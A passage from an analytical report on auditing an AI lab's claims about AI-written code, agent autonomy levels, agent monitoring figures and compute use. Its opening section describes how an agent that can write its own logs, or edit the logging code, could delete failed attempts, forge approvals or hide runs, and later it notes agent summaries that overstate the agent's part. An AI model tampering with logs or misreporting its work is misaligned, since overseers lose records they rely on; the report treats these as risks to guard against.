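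### Keeping agents away from their own logs

Schneier and Kelsey warn that no method can protect entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. An agent that can write to its own log has the same power, so it could delete a failed attempt or add an approval that no person gave. It could also damage the log by accident, for example by deleting a folder of old traces when asked to free up disk space.

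It is safest to have a separate service record each of the agent's model and tool calls as they happen, and to give the agent no password to the log. *Right to History* (2026) proposes recording agents' actions at the operating-system level, so that the record does not rely on agents to report what they have done. An agent's own notes can still help an auditor understand a task, but the log should label them as the agent's account.

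Password controls do not cover the logging software itself. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, presumably including some of the code that records what Claude does. A small change to that code could make the log omit a whole class of agent runs, and every later root and proof would still be valid. A person outside the team that builds the agents should therefore approve each change to the logging code, and the auditor should repeat the test runs after any major change.

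## Checking code-authorship figures with assistant telemetry and version control

A complete, unaltered log can still measure something different from the published figure. This problem is especially likely with figures for the share of code written by AI, because a line of code passes through several stages and a different system records each one. An AI assistant proposes the line, someone accepts it into a file, a commit saves it, and a merge adds it to the company's shared codebase. Developers delete or rewrite many lines along the way. To check the figure, the auditor has to find out at which stage the company counted lines, then trace some of them from one stage to the next.

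### What coding assistants record

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send usage data to a server the customer chooses, in a common format called OpenTelemetry. Anthropic's guide *Monitoring* explains how to switch this on. The data include running totals of sessions, tokens, lines added and removed, commits, and pull requests. For each accepted edit, they also show whether the user or a setting accepted it.

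Customers have to turn the export on, and even then it leaves out much of what an auditor would want.

| Record | Default setting | What the auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the user's instructions | Length only | See what the person asked for |
| Text of Claude's replies | Length only | See what Claude proposed |
| Commands and other tool inputs | Off | See which files Claude changed |
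| Hash of each commit Claude makes | Off | Find the session's code in the codebase |
| Name of the repository | Off | Separate research code from other code |

The missing commit hashes are the biggest gap when checking what share of merged code AI wrote. The auditor might see that Claude Code added 5,000 lines on Tuesday but have no direct way to find out whether any of them were merged. According to Anthropic, developers can also switch off part of the export unless an administrator has locked the setting. Sessions that use a direct API key (a password for programs) identify only the installation of Claude Code, so an engineer with two laptops could look like two people, which would distort any figure for code per engineer.

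These are the defaults for customers, and Anthropic may record more about its own staff. It mentions an "attribution pipeline" behind its 80% figure but does not explain how the pipeline works. The auditor would need to see the pipeline's code and the settings that applied during the period.

GitHub Copilot is an assistant that works mainly inside code editors, and most of its usage data comes from the editor. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* calls the line counts a "directional measure" of output. The counts omit people with old versions of the software. If a network setting blocks the editor's data, GitHub can often still tell from its servers that someone used Copilot, but not how many lines it wrote for them. A team could therefore appear to use Copilot every day and produce nothing with it. The metrics also leave out Copilot chats on GitHub's website and mobile app.

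Counts of accepted suggestions are a poor measure of agents' work. Copilot's agents write directly into files without asking the user to accept each edit, so in GitHub's sample report agents add 2,342 lines with no acceptances. In chat, GitHub counts copying with the Copy button as an acceptance, but not copying with Ctrl+C.

An AI-authorship percentage can also mislead if its denominator leaves out code typed by hand. The "agent contribution" percentage on Copilot's dashboard appears to cover only lines that came through Copilot. If agents write 900 lines, and people accept another 100 as suggestions and type 1,000 by hand, the dashboard would show 90%, although AI wrote half the code.

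Software updates can create a false trend. According to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), Copilot's command-line version always reported zero suggested lines until July 2026. Newer versions also stopped counting the same edit twice. Correcting the zeros raises the totals and removing the duplicates lowers them, so an auditor comparing June with August should ask which versions people were running.

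Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, reports the number of AI-written lines in each commit, which makes it easier to connect the assistant's work to the codebase. In one example from Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API*, a commit adds 120 lines, of which 50 come from accepted completions, 40 come from agent edits, and 30 are "non-AI". Cursor calculates the last number by subtraction, so code pasted from another chatbot or written by Claude Code in a separate window would count as non-AI. The result also can't go below zero, so if the AI counts added up to 130 lines in a 120-line commit, the report would show zero non-AI lines and no sign of an error.

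Cursor offers this data only to customers on its Enterprise plan and warns that an amended commit may appear twice. In a forum post titled *Add background agent commits to AI code tracking API*, a user complained that the data omitted commits by background agents. Cursor now has a category for commits from the cloud, so it may have fixed this.

### Labels for individual lines

Git can show who last changed each line of a file, but not whether the change came from a person or an AI system, according to Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026). Cursor's *Agent Trace*, a proposed open standard, labels files or ranges of lines with the model and conversation that produced them. Despite its name, it does not record an agent's whole run. If several assistants adopted the format, an auditor could read all their labels with one program.

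The tool Git AI already attaches such labels to commits. In an example from Git AI, the label attributes lines 1 to 8 and 10 to 21 of a file to one agent session, and line 9 and lines 22 to 30 to another. The label also links to the full session, so an auditor could trace a line of code to the conversation behind it. Git AI has announced that it is now part of OpenAI, so anyone auditing OpenAI should treat these labels as the company's own records.

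### What version control adds

Version control is a second source of evidence because it shows what reached the codebase, whichever assistant people used. Each Git commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who saved it in its current form. Git takes both names from settings that the user can edit. When an agent works under an engineer's account, both fields usually contain the engineer's name. A digital signature on the commit is harder to fake, but it only proves that a person or agent had access to the signing key.

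A commit trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, such as one naming Cursor as co-author. Typo, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, says in its help page *AI Coding Impact* that Cursor adds its trailer automatically. By default, Typo classifies a whole pull request as AI work if any of its commits has an AI co-author, so a pull request with 950 lines by a person and 50 by an agent would count entirely as AI work.

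The code-hosting platform also keeps review records, which show who approved each pull request, when, and what they asked the author to change. These records are becoming more important because people are checking less code before they commit it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports Cursor data showing that the share of developers who let agents commit without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% in a month. The newsletter takes this to mean that these developers no longer check the code themselves. But they may still read it in the pull request, where an auditor could look for their comments.

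### How routine changes break attribution

Developers constantly tidy their commits, and many of these routine operations separate AI-written code from the record that says so.

| Operation | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Squashing (combining several commits into one) | One AI trailer covers human lines as well, or the trailer disappears |
| Rebasing (replaying commits on top of newer code) | The commits get new hashes, so older records no longer match them |
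| Automatic reformatting | Whoever ran the formatter appears to have written every line it changed |
| Moving or renaming a file | The label stays behind, or the whole file counts as new code |
| Copying and pasting | The new copy has no label |
| Deleting a trailer | The AI-written commit looks like human work |

For example, suppose a pull request contains a 400-line commit by an agent, marked with a trailer, and a 100-line commit by a person. Squashing combines them into one 500-line commit. A count based on trailers then attributes 500 lines to AI if the trailer survives and none if it doesn't, although the correct number is 400.

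Git AI tries to repair its labels after each operation. After a rebase, it goes through the new commits in order and matches their contents to the old labels. After a squash, it combines the labels of the squashed commits. But according to Git AI, keeping labels through a squash on a hosting platform such as GitHub requires extra software, and labels do not follow a renamed file. In October 2025, Git AI also warned that formatters could cause AI-written lines to be labeled as human.

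Changes to the assistants can have the same effect. Git AI found that Copilot, Codex and Cursor had each changed the names or tools their agents used for editing, which silently left some AI edits untracked. Git AI has since fixed the problem, but until then a company's chart could have shown a fall in AI-written code when its engineers had only updated their software.

Agent Trace is also vulnerable when a commit changes after the label is written. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* discusses this problem and proposes using Jujutsu, a version-control tool whose identifiers stay the same when a developer rewrites a change.

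Morrison's *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* proposes signing a hash of the files' contents instead of the commit hash, so that the signature survives rebasing and squashing. But that hash covers every file in the repository, so it would change if a rebase brought in a colleague's work. The document is an individual proposal that no standards body has adopted.

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by asking the company to keep the original branches, where the separate commits still exist. Git can also ignore changes in spacing, follow lines that moved between files, and skip commits the company listed as pure reformatting. A deleted trailer is harder to recover, but the session that produced the code may still appear in the assistant's telemetry.

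### One month and four percentages

The choice of record can change AI's calculated share of code by more than 30 percentage points. Suppose a laboratory merges 1,000,000 lines in a month and calculates that share in four ways.

| What the laboratory counts as AI code | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI edits accepted in the editor | 900,000 / 1,000,000 | 90% |
| All lines in commits with an AI trailer | 800,000 / 1,000,000 | 80% |
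| AI lines that survive to the merge | 620,000 / 1,000,000 | 62% |
| Surviving AI lines, without machine-generated code | 460,000 / 800,000 | 57.5% |

The numerator of the 90% figure includes lines that developers deleted before the merge, so the figure isn't really a share. If agents had written every feature twice and people had kept the better version, the laboratory would have had 1,800,000 accepted lines and a result of 180%.

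The 80% is the share of merged code in commits that AI contributed to. Of those 800,000 lines, AI might have written 590,000 and people 210,000. If AI also wrote 30,000 lines in commits without a trailer, its total is 620,000, or 62% of the 1,000,000 merged lines.

Even the 62% depends on what "survive" means. If a person renames one variable in a line that AI wrote, the laboratory has to decide whether the line still counts as AI-written. Suppose people made small changes like this to 50,000 lines, and the laboratory counted all those lines as human-written. Counting them as AI-written instead would raise the share to 67%.

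The last row removes code that an ordinary program generated, such as long lists of the software packages a project uses. The month's total includes 200,000 such lines, and the telemetry counted 160,000 of them as AI-written because an agent had run the program. Removing all 200,000 leaves 460,000 AI lines out of 800,000. This is the best of the four measures of who wrote the code.

A developer could publicly report any of these four numbers as "the share of our code written by AI". Anthropic defines its figure of more than 80% as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. That definition rules out the first method, but it is unclear whether the company counts whole commits or individual lines.

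Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its pipeline misses some of Claude's work and counts auto-generated code among the lines not attributed to Claude. If 100,000 of every million merged lines were auto-generated and none were credited to Claude, removing them would raise Claude's share from 80% to about 89%. In the invented month, removing generated code lowered the AI share because most of that code had been credited to AI. The auditor therefore needs to check how Anthropic's pipeline attributes the output when Claude runs a code generator.

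The company's leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used this broader estimate in its headline. The apparent rise from 80% in May to the prospectus's 90% in September may therefore reflect a broader definition as well as Claude writing more of the code. An auditor could check this by applying the September definition to the May records.

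### Detecting AI code without telemetry

A third approach is to look for signs of AI in the code itself, without using the records. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish Python functions written by people from those written by AI. They applied it to tens of millions of GitHub commits and estimated that AI was writing about 30% of American contributors' Python functions by the end of 2024. In tests, the classifier had an AUC of about 0.96, meaning it would score a random AI function higher than a random human one about 96% of the time.

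An auditor can correct for a classifier's mistakes if they know its error rates. Suppose it flags a share *a* of AI functions and a share *b* of human functions. If it flags a share *f* of all the functions in a codebase, the estimated true share is:

(*f* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

With *a* at 90%, *b* at 5% and *f* at 57.7%, the estimate is 62%. But error rates measured on public code may not apply inside an AI company. If the classifier flags 15% of the company's human-written functions, the true share is only about 57%. The problem is worse when AI's share is small. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of human code would do little to check Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before February 2025.

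The auditor could retrain the classifier on the company's own code, using files written before the company had coding assistants as examples of human code. The auditor would also need code samples from the company's latest models, which may write differently from the models of 2024. Even then, the method would work best as a rough check, where the company would have to explain a large discrepancy, such as a reported 80% against a corrected estimate of 40%.

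Researchers who study agents' pull requests usually look for visible markers, such as a bot's account name or a line in the description. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected about 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents. They found that agents often worked faster than people, but projects accepted the agents' pull requests less often. Robbes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched for traces of coding agents in 129,134 GitHub projects and estimated that about 16% to 23% had adopted them. Both methods can miss an agent's work if someone has removed the markers.

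Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, 54.9% of those without further changes and the rest after revisions by people or agents. This supports counting code when it is merged, since counting it when the agent wrote it would have included the rejected work. The percentages may differ at an AI company, where the person who asks for a change often has a say in merging it.

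### Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person

Anthropic's other code figure, the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer, doesn't depend on who wrote each line. An auditor could recalculate it from the codebase and a list of contributors. But Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. Output was flat until 2024 and then began to rise, so including 2025 would raise the baseline. If output in 2025 averaged 1.75 times the earlier level, for example, an eightfold rise over 2024 would be about sevenfold over the five-year average.

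The average also depends on who is counted. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that Anthropic's chart counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. Sales staff who start using Claude to write small programs therefore join the denominator and probably lower the average, and the average rises if occasional contributors stop contributing.

Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity over quality, so in a July 2026 note Kwa tried to estimate how much of the eightfold rise was a real gain in productivity. He wanted to measure "researcher uplift", or how much faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it.

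His simplest model treats research output *Y* as a combination of code *C* and everything else *N*, such as thinking and discussing results:

*Y* = *C*ᵝ × *N*¹⁻ᵝ

If code output grows by a factor of *M* and the other work doesn't change, research output grows by a factor of *M*ᵝ, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding, so an eightfold rise in code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

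The model assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, but extra code might be almost useless without more thinking, or it might replace some of the thinking. Kwa tested a range of possibilities and found that the uplift stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9 across most of them. If extra code were nearly useless, researchers would move their time to other work, so code could have grown eightfold only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for research.

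This result is stable partly because the figure happens to be eight. Applying the same equations to the 45-fold rise that Anthropic reported for the third quarter gives an uplift of about 6.7 in the simple model, but from 3.7 to 12 across the same range of relationships. The larger figure is therefore much less informative about research, even if an auditor confirms every line.

The assumed share of time researchers spent coding before AI has a bigger effect on the original estimate. If the share was 30% rather than 50%, the uplift falls from 2.8 to about 1.9, and if it was 70%, the uplift rises to about 4.3. Kwa says he is very uncertain about the 50% figure and that a fuller analysis should vary it. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before 2025.

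Kwa also considers whether the new code is as valuable as the old. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which reduces his uplift estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2.

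He doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Code per person was about 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, and reached eight times the baseline two quarters later. For longer code to explain that increase, AI's code would have had to become far wordier in six months. But engineers may also be producing more code that nobody needs, such as a polished chart for a single meeting. Kwa accepts that this may be happening, and that people may also write extra code with AI because they enjoy it. Version control can't distinguish this extra code from useful work, because both are merged.

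Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which he presents as his own opinion. Claude checked his mathematics, but no other person did. His colleague Nate Rush thinks he relies too heavily on one metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real rise in code might be closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simple model would then give an uplift of only about 1.6.

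Rush's objection seems right on the available evidence, because the note depends on the value of the code and Anthropic has published only the amount. An auditor with access to the codebase could improve the estimate by checking how much of the new code is still in use after three months, comparing the length of AI-written and human-written solutions to similar problems, and counting lines that other code never calls.

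Even the higher estimate would be compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power, which coding agents do not increase. Using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.8 for researchers would speed up research and development as a whole by a factor of about 1.8.

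### From a share of code to a share of research

A laboratory that has verified the 57.5% in the example still doesn't know how much of its research AI does. If coding is half of the work and AI does 57.5% of the coding, that accounts for about 29% of the research. AI's total share could be anywhere from about 29%, if people choose and interpret every experiment, to about 79%, if AI does all of that too.

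The calculation also weights coding work by lines of code, which has the same drawback as counting every task equally. A researcher may spend three days finding a bug and fix it by changing one line, while an agent writes 2,000 lines of routine tests in ten minutes.

Who wrote the code is also a separate question from who directed the work. If a researcher specifies each function and rejects four attempts before accepting the fifth, AI wrote every line that was merged. If the researcher types "make training faster" and an agent works alone for six hours, the codebase may look much the same. The first case is closer to AL3 and the second to AL4, and the auditor would need the agent's log to tell them apart.

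## Reading agent logs to see who directed the work

An agent trace can show what a person asked for, what the agent did, and when the person stepped in, so it is the most useful record for telling AL3 from AL4. It also gives the auditor evidence partly separate from the Slack messages and documents that Anthropic used to build its automation index.

### The fields of a trace

Claude Code can export usage data in the OpenTelemetry format. A trace in this format consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a call to the model, with its start and end times and a link to the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool.

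An auditor would look for seven fields.

| Field | OpenTelemetry record | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Trace ID, and a conversation ID for the whole session | Gathers the records of one run |
| Parent run | ID of the parent span | Connects a sub-agent to the agent that started it |
| Model | Name of the model | Shows which AI system did the work |
| Instruction | Input messages (optional) | Shows what the person asked for |
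| Tool calls | A span for each call, with inputs and outputs optional | Shows what the agent did |
| Approvals | No span type of their own | Shows who accepted each step |
| Result | Output messages (optional) and any error | Shows how the run ended |

To check approvals, the auditor needs the tool's own records, such as Claude Code's record of whether a user or a setting accepted an edit. Optional log fields, such as the text of the instructions, matter just as much. If the company never stored the instructions, the auditor can see that an agent made 200 tool calls but not whether someone told it which calls to make.

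The conversation ID may be missing too. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* calls for it only when a tool has it readily available. Without it, a task that an engineer starts on Monday and resumes on Tuesday can look like two unrelated tasks.

The format is also still changing. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry labelled the agent conventions "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says tools that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep using it by default. Auditors who search only for the new field name would miss those tools' records, so they should ask which version each tool used during the period.

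### From a trace to a level

Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes Anthropic as saying that at AL4, AI "can complete most of [a] task end-to-end". The word "can" needs clarifying, because a trace shows only what the agent did on one occasion. If Anthropic rates what Claude is able to do, a task could count as AL4 even though a person did most of it that month.

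Assuming the level describes the work as it happened, the auditor can compare four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | AL3 | AL4 | AL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | A person | A person | Often an agent |
| First instruction | Gives the method or the first steps | Gives the desired outcome | None, or a very general aim |
| Human corrections | Frequent, often choosing the next step | Occasional | Few or none |
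| Acceptance | A person checks each part | A person approves the finished work | Little or no human review |

The goal does little to distinguish AL3 from AL4, since a person normally sets it at both levels. The first instruction and the corrections are more informative. "Make the test suite faster" leaves the method to the agent, while "Replace the date parser in these three files, then rerun the tests" specifies it.

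The auditor should judge each human intervention by what it changed. Telling an agent to abandon its theory and check the network gives it direction, unlike clicking "yes" when it asks permission to run a command. A person can also take over without sending a message, by editing a file themselves. That edit may appear only in version control, so the auditor has to compare commit times with the trace.

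To judge who directed the work, an auditor has to read the human messages as well as count them, because a simple measure such as the number of tool calls per message would be misleading. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions found that Claude did more work per instruction when the person had more expertise in the subject. A beginner may send ten messages without settling any of the important choices that an expert might settle in two sentences.

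### One trace and one Slack thread

Suppose a laboratory wants its nightly evaluation of a new model to finish sooner. It stores the text of messages to and from its agents, but not what their tools return. The trace of the task has eight entries:

| Time | Operation | Recorded detail |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Engineer invokes agent | "Get the nightly evaluation under 20 minutes" |
| 10:03 | Agent reads a Slack thread | Successful; contents not stored |
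| 10:05 | Agent calls the model | Reply sets out a two-step plan |
| 10:11 | Agent edits a file | Sorts questions by length; a setting accepts the edit |
| 10:20 | Agent starts a testing sub-agent | Evaluation takes 31 minutes |
| 10:58 | Agent edits a file | Stores repeated text for reuse; a setting accepts the edit |
| 11:05 | Agent starts a second testing sub-agent | Evaluation takes 18 minutes |
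| 13:10 | Engineer approves the pull request | No comments |

On this evidence, the task belongs at AL4. The engineer specified an outcome but no method, never corrected the agent, and approved the finished work. The agent appears to have made the plan, tested it, and tried a second idea when the first was not enough.

The auditor then opens the Slack thread and sees that at 9:40 the engineer told a colleague the evaluation was slow because it processed long and short questions together. The engineer proposed sorting the questions by length and, if that wasn't enough, storing the instructions that every question repeats. The agent read this at 10:03 and carried out both steps in the same order. If the rating guide moves a task to AL3 once a person has chosen the method for more than one step, the auditor now rates this task AL3.

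The auditor should also ask where the engineer got the idea. If it came from an earlier conversation with Claude, AI supplied the plan, and the task could return to AL4. Similarly, if an engineer asks one agent to write detailed instructions for another, the second agent's trace would suggest close human direction even if the engineer wrote only one sentence.

### Turning runs into tasks

Because the task in this example includes two testing sub-agents, a laboratory that counted every run would report three AI tasks instead of one. A rater that looked at each testing run separately would find no human involvement and might choose AL5. The auditor can avoid both errors by following the parent links back to the first run and giving the whole task one level.

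Those links depend on how each company sets up its software. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools, advises having the calling agent record the handoff and giving every agent its own name. Its display labels an unnamed agent "Unknown". *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, by a developer of the Drupal website software, describes a tag that is identical for a parent agent and its sub-agents. Every program that reads those records has to rebuild the grouping itself, and no program could read one new tag. An auditor's count could differ from the company's only because the two grouped the same records differently.

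A company can inflate AI's share of the work by leaving out abandoned runs. Suppose engineers give agents 100 tasks, the agents finish 60, and the engineers abandon the other 40 runs and do those tasks by hand. A log of only the successful runs would show AI doing 100% of the work, but the correct share is 60%. To find it, the auditor has to trace what the engineers did after each abandoned run. Some of those tasks may still belong at AL3, because a person may have kept most of the agent's code.

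Retries cause a similar problem. An engineer who dislikes an agent's approach may close the session and start again with a better instruction. If the engineer does this four times, the logs show five sessions without human corrections, even though each restart was a correction. To find these restarts, the auditor can look for runs by the same person, in the same repository, with similar instructions a short time apart. Automatic retries after a network failure are not corrections, because nobody chose them, and the auditor can usually recognise them from the recorded error.

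### Approvals, conversations and summaries

An approval in the log may not mean that anyone read the work. The auditor can separate approvals by people from those granted automatically by settings, then compare how long each person took with how much work they approved. Someone who approves 900 changed lines after four seconds has not reviewed them, unless they had already read them elsewhere. The difference between approval and review is becoming more important. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, which found that agents were working more independently than before.

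In the example, the auditor had reason to question the AL4 rating only because the engineer happened to write the plan in a Slack thread instead of discussing it in person. The best remedy for unwritten plans is to ask the engineer, preferably within a few days, who thought of the method and when. Because engineers may misremember their own part, or want to exaggerate it or play it down, the auditor should record the level suggested by the documents separately from the level after the interview. If interviews move 15 of 100 sampled tasks from AL4 to AL3, readers should know that this correction came from people's recollections.

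The agent's own summaries can also cause errors. At the end of the evaluation task, the agent might write that it "identified the cause of the slowdown and designed a fix". A rater who read only that sentence would credit the agent with the engineer's diagnosis. Agents may also summarise the early part of a long session to save space, and the summary can omit a person's correction. The auditor should work from the original messages and tool calls, and use summaries only to find the right place in a trace. An AI rater also makes mistakes, so the auditor needs to measure its error rate on tasks that people have rated.

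### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

Alongside its index, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its agents. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that a monitoring system screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) adds that a second monitor examines certain records afterwards and flags one to two cases per 1,000. An auditor with the logs could recompute most of these figures.

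| Published figure | Records needed | What the auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 agents at once | Start and end of every run | The number, once the company defines a running agent |
| Every action screened | Tool calls matched to screening decisions | Whether any logged action escaped screening |
| More than a billion decisions | Screening records | The number |
| One in 47,000 blocked | Outcome of each decision | The rate, but not whether the blocks were right |
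| One to two per 1,000 flagged afterwards | The second monitor's results and the records it examined | The rate, once the company states what it counts |

For the first figure, the auditor would count the runs that had started but not finished at each moment, then average those counts over the month. The company has to say whether sub-agents count, whether an agent waiting overnight for a reply counts as running, and whether 30,000 is an average or the number running in a typical busy hour.

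Without the logs, an outsider can only check whether the figures are plausible together. If 30,000 agents ran throughout August, they ran for about 22.3 million hours in total. A billion decisions would then be about 45 per agent per hour, or one every 80 seconds, which is believable for agents that spend much of their time waiting. At one block per 47,000 decisions, there would be at least 21,000 blocks in the month, or nearly 700 a day.

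The second monitor's rate is harder to interpret. If it applied to all billion decisions, it would produce one to two million flags in August, far more than staff could read, so the monitor probably examines a smaller set of records or counts whole sessions instead of single decisions. To find out how many flags reached a person, the auditor would need the tickets or messages that reported the flags to staff, and evidence that someone opened them.

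None of these figures shows who directed the work. The monitor makes screening decisions whether an agent follows an engineer's detailed plan or works from a one-sentence instruction, and it may block nothing in either case. A block is also not a human correction, so a rater should not treat it as a sign of close direction.

### The time and money a log review takes

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an idea of what outside log review requires. After an incident in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its agent logs. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, and a separate set of more than 70,000 messages and files.

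The reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They used the second visit partly to ask how OpenAI had put the data together. OpenAI arranged the third after they pointed out gaps, and gave them a more complete set of transcripts, though a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The reviewers didn't learn until the third visit that a label they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. An auditor with one short visit and no chance to ask follow-up questions could easily leave a mistake like that in the final report.

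The transcripts were so long that the reviewers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". In one chart, METR merged two categories because its classifier had particular trouble telling them apart. A model could have just as much trouble distinguishing AL3 from AL4, so people would need to check a sample of its ratings against the original traces.

METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for calls to a company's models. OpenAI provided the credits for free, along with unusually high limits on how fast METR could use them. METR took no other payment. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the model METR used to read the logs came from the same family as one under investigation. It might therefore have overlooked the same things.

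The credits come to about $300 per transcript, including the cost of METR's experiments. At that rate, reading one trace per task would cost about $92,000 for a sample of 300 tasks and about $4.6 million for all 15,000 tasks behind Anthropic's index. Ordinary coding traces are probably much shorter and cheaper to read, though many tasks involve several runs. Even so, few nonprofits could pay such sums regularly without help from the companies they audit. More organisations could soon face this problem, because Stan reports that California's legislature has passed a version of SB 813 that requires a state agency to certify independent verifiers by January 2028.

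If the company supplies the credits, the access agreement can fix the amount in advance so that the company cannot cut off the analysis when the auditor finds something awkward. The auditor could also have a second model rate part of the sample and compare its ratings with those of the first. Most companies would not accept sending private traces to a rival developer's service, but the auditor could run an openly available model on the company's own machines.

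## Checking AI-use figures against compute records

Every token an AI agent reads or writes takes time on an accelerator, the kind of chip that runs AI models, and systems other than the coding tool record that time. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can use the records to catch a company that reports more agent work than its chips could have done, or one whose chips ran far more agents than it reports.

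| Record | Who produces it | What it measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | The company's software for assigning jobs to chips | Which job held which chips, and for how long | A job can hold a chip without using it |
| Cloud invoice | The provider that rents out the chips | The capacity the company pays for | A fixed contract costs the same whether or not the chips are busy |
| Power meter | The data centre's operator | The electricity that a building or group of servers draws | It gives little information about which program was running |

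The invoice is usually the hardest of the three for an AI company to falsify, because another company issues it. Anthropic's suppliers are not entirely independent, since Amazon and Google also invest in the company, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* points out. But a supplier has little reason to omit chips from an invoice, because it would be paid less.

### Accounting for every accelerator-hour

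The auditor starts by listing the company's clusters, which are groups of connected chips. The list should come from contracts and invoices, because the company's own list could omit a cluster. It should include rented chips as well as owned ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the two because some developers mainly use capacity that belongs to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives estimates for five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company's list shows much less capacity than Epoch estimates, the auditor should ask why. Engineers may also use another company's coding agent, which runs on chips that won't appear in the list.

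The auditor then needs a common unit of compute. Anthropic runs its work on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. These chips do different amounts of work in an hour, but a company can convert all its chip hours to hours on one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100. It has to publish the conversion rates, because they depend on the task. A chip that is twice as fast as an H100 at training may be three times as fast at running a finished model.

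Next, the auditor assigns the accelerator-hours to different uses. Suppose a laboratory has 20,000 identical accelerators, which gives it 14.4 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. "Inference" in this table means running a model the laboratory has already trained.

| Use | Accelerator-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | 6,000,000 | 41.7% |
| Experiments | 3,000,000 | 20.8% |
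| Internal inference | 1,200,000 | 8.3% |
| Serving customers | 3,000,000 | 20.8% |
| Idle | 600,000 | 4.2% |
| Unexplained | 600,000 | 4.2% |
| Capacity on the invoices | 14,400,000 | 100% |

Only part of internal inference is agents doing research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) also includes evaluations, coding agents and reinforcement-learning rollouts in internal inference. Rollouts are practice attempts that a model learns from, and they can use enormous numbers of tokens without doing any research work. The auditor can separate research agents from other uses by sorting the compute hours by the account or key that requested them. An agent may use its engineer's key, so the auditor also needs the record of which program started each job.

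An agent might use two accelerator-hours to plan and launch an experiment that then runs for 5,000. The company could count those 5,000 hours as AI-driven research or as ordinary experiments, but it has to choose one rule and publish it. Dean and Larsen propose that each research job's log entry identify the agent that launched it, which would let an auditor calculate the total both ways.

The last step is to explain the missing 600,000 hours. The chips may have been running jobs that crashed before the scheduler logged them, or they may have been idle. A power meter can help distinguish the two. Assume that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle. The month's electricity would come to about 19.0 gigawatt-hours if the chips were idle during the missing hours and 19.6 if they were busy. The difference is only 3%, so the auditor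 would first have to measure the chips' real power draw.

### How many chips 30,000 agents need

The auditor can test Anthropic's published count of agents with a rough calculation. The first number in this table comes from Anthropic, as Soni reported it, and the others are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 30,000 | Anthropic's figure for August 2026 |
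| Writing speed of each agent | 50 tokens a second | Assumed, with no pauses |
| Operations per token | 4 × 10¹¹ | Assumed: two for each of 200 billion active parameters |
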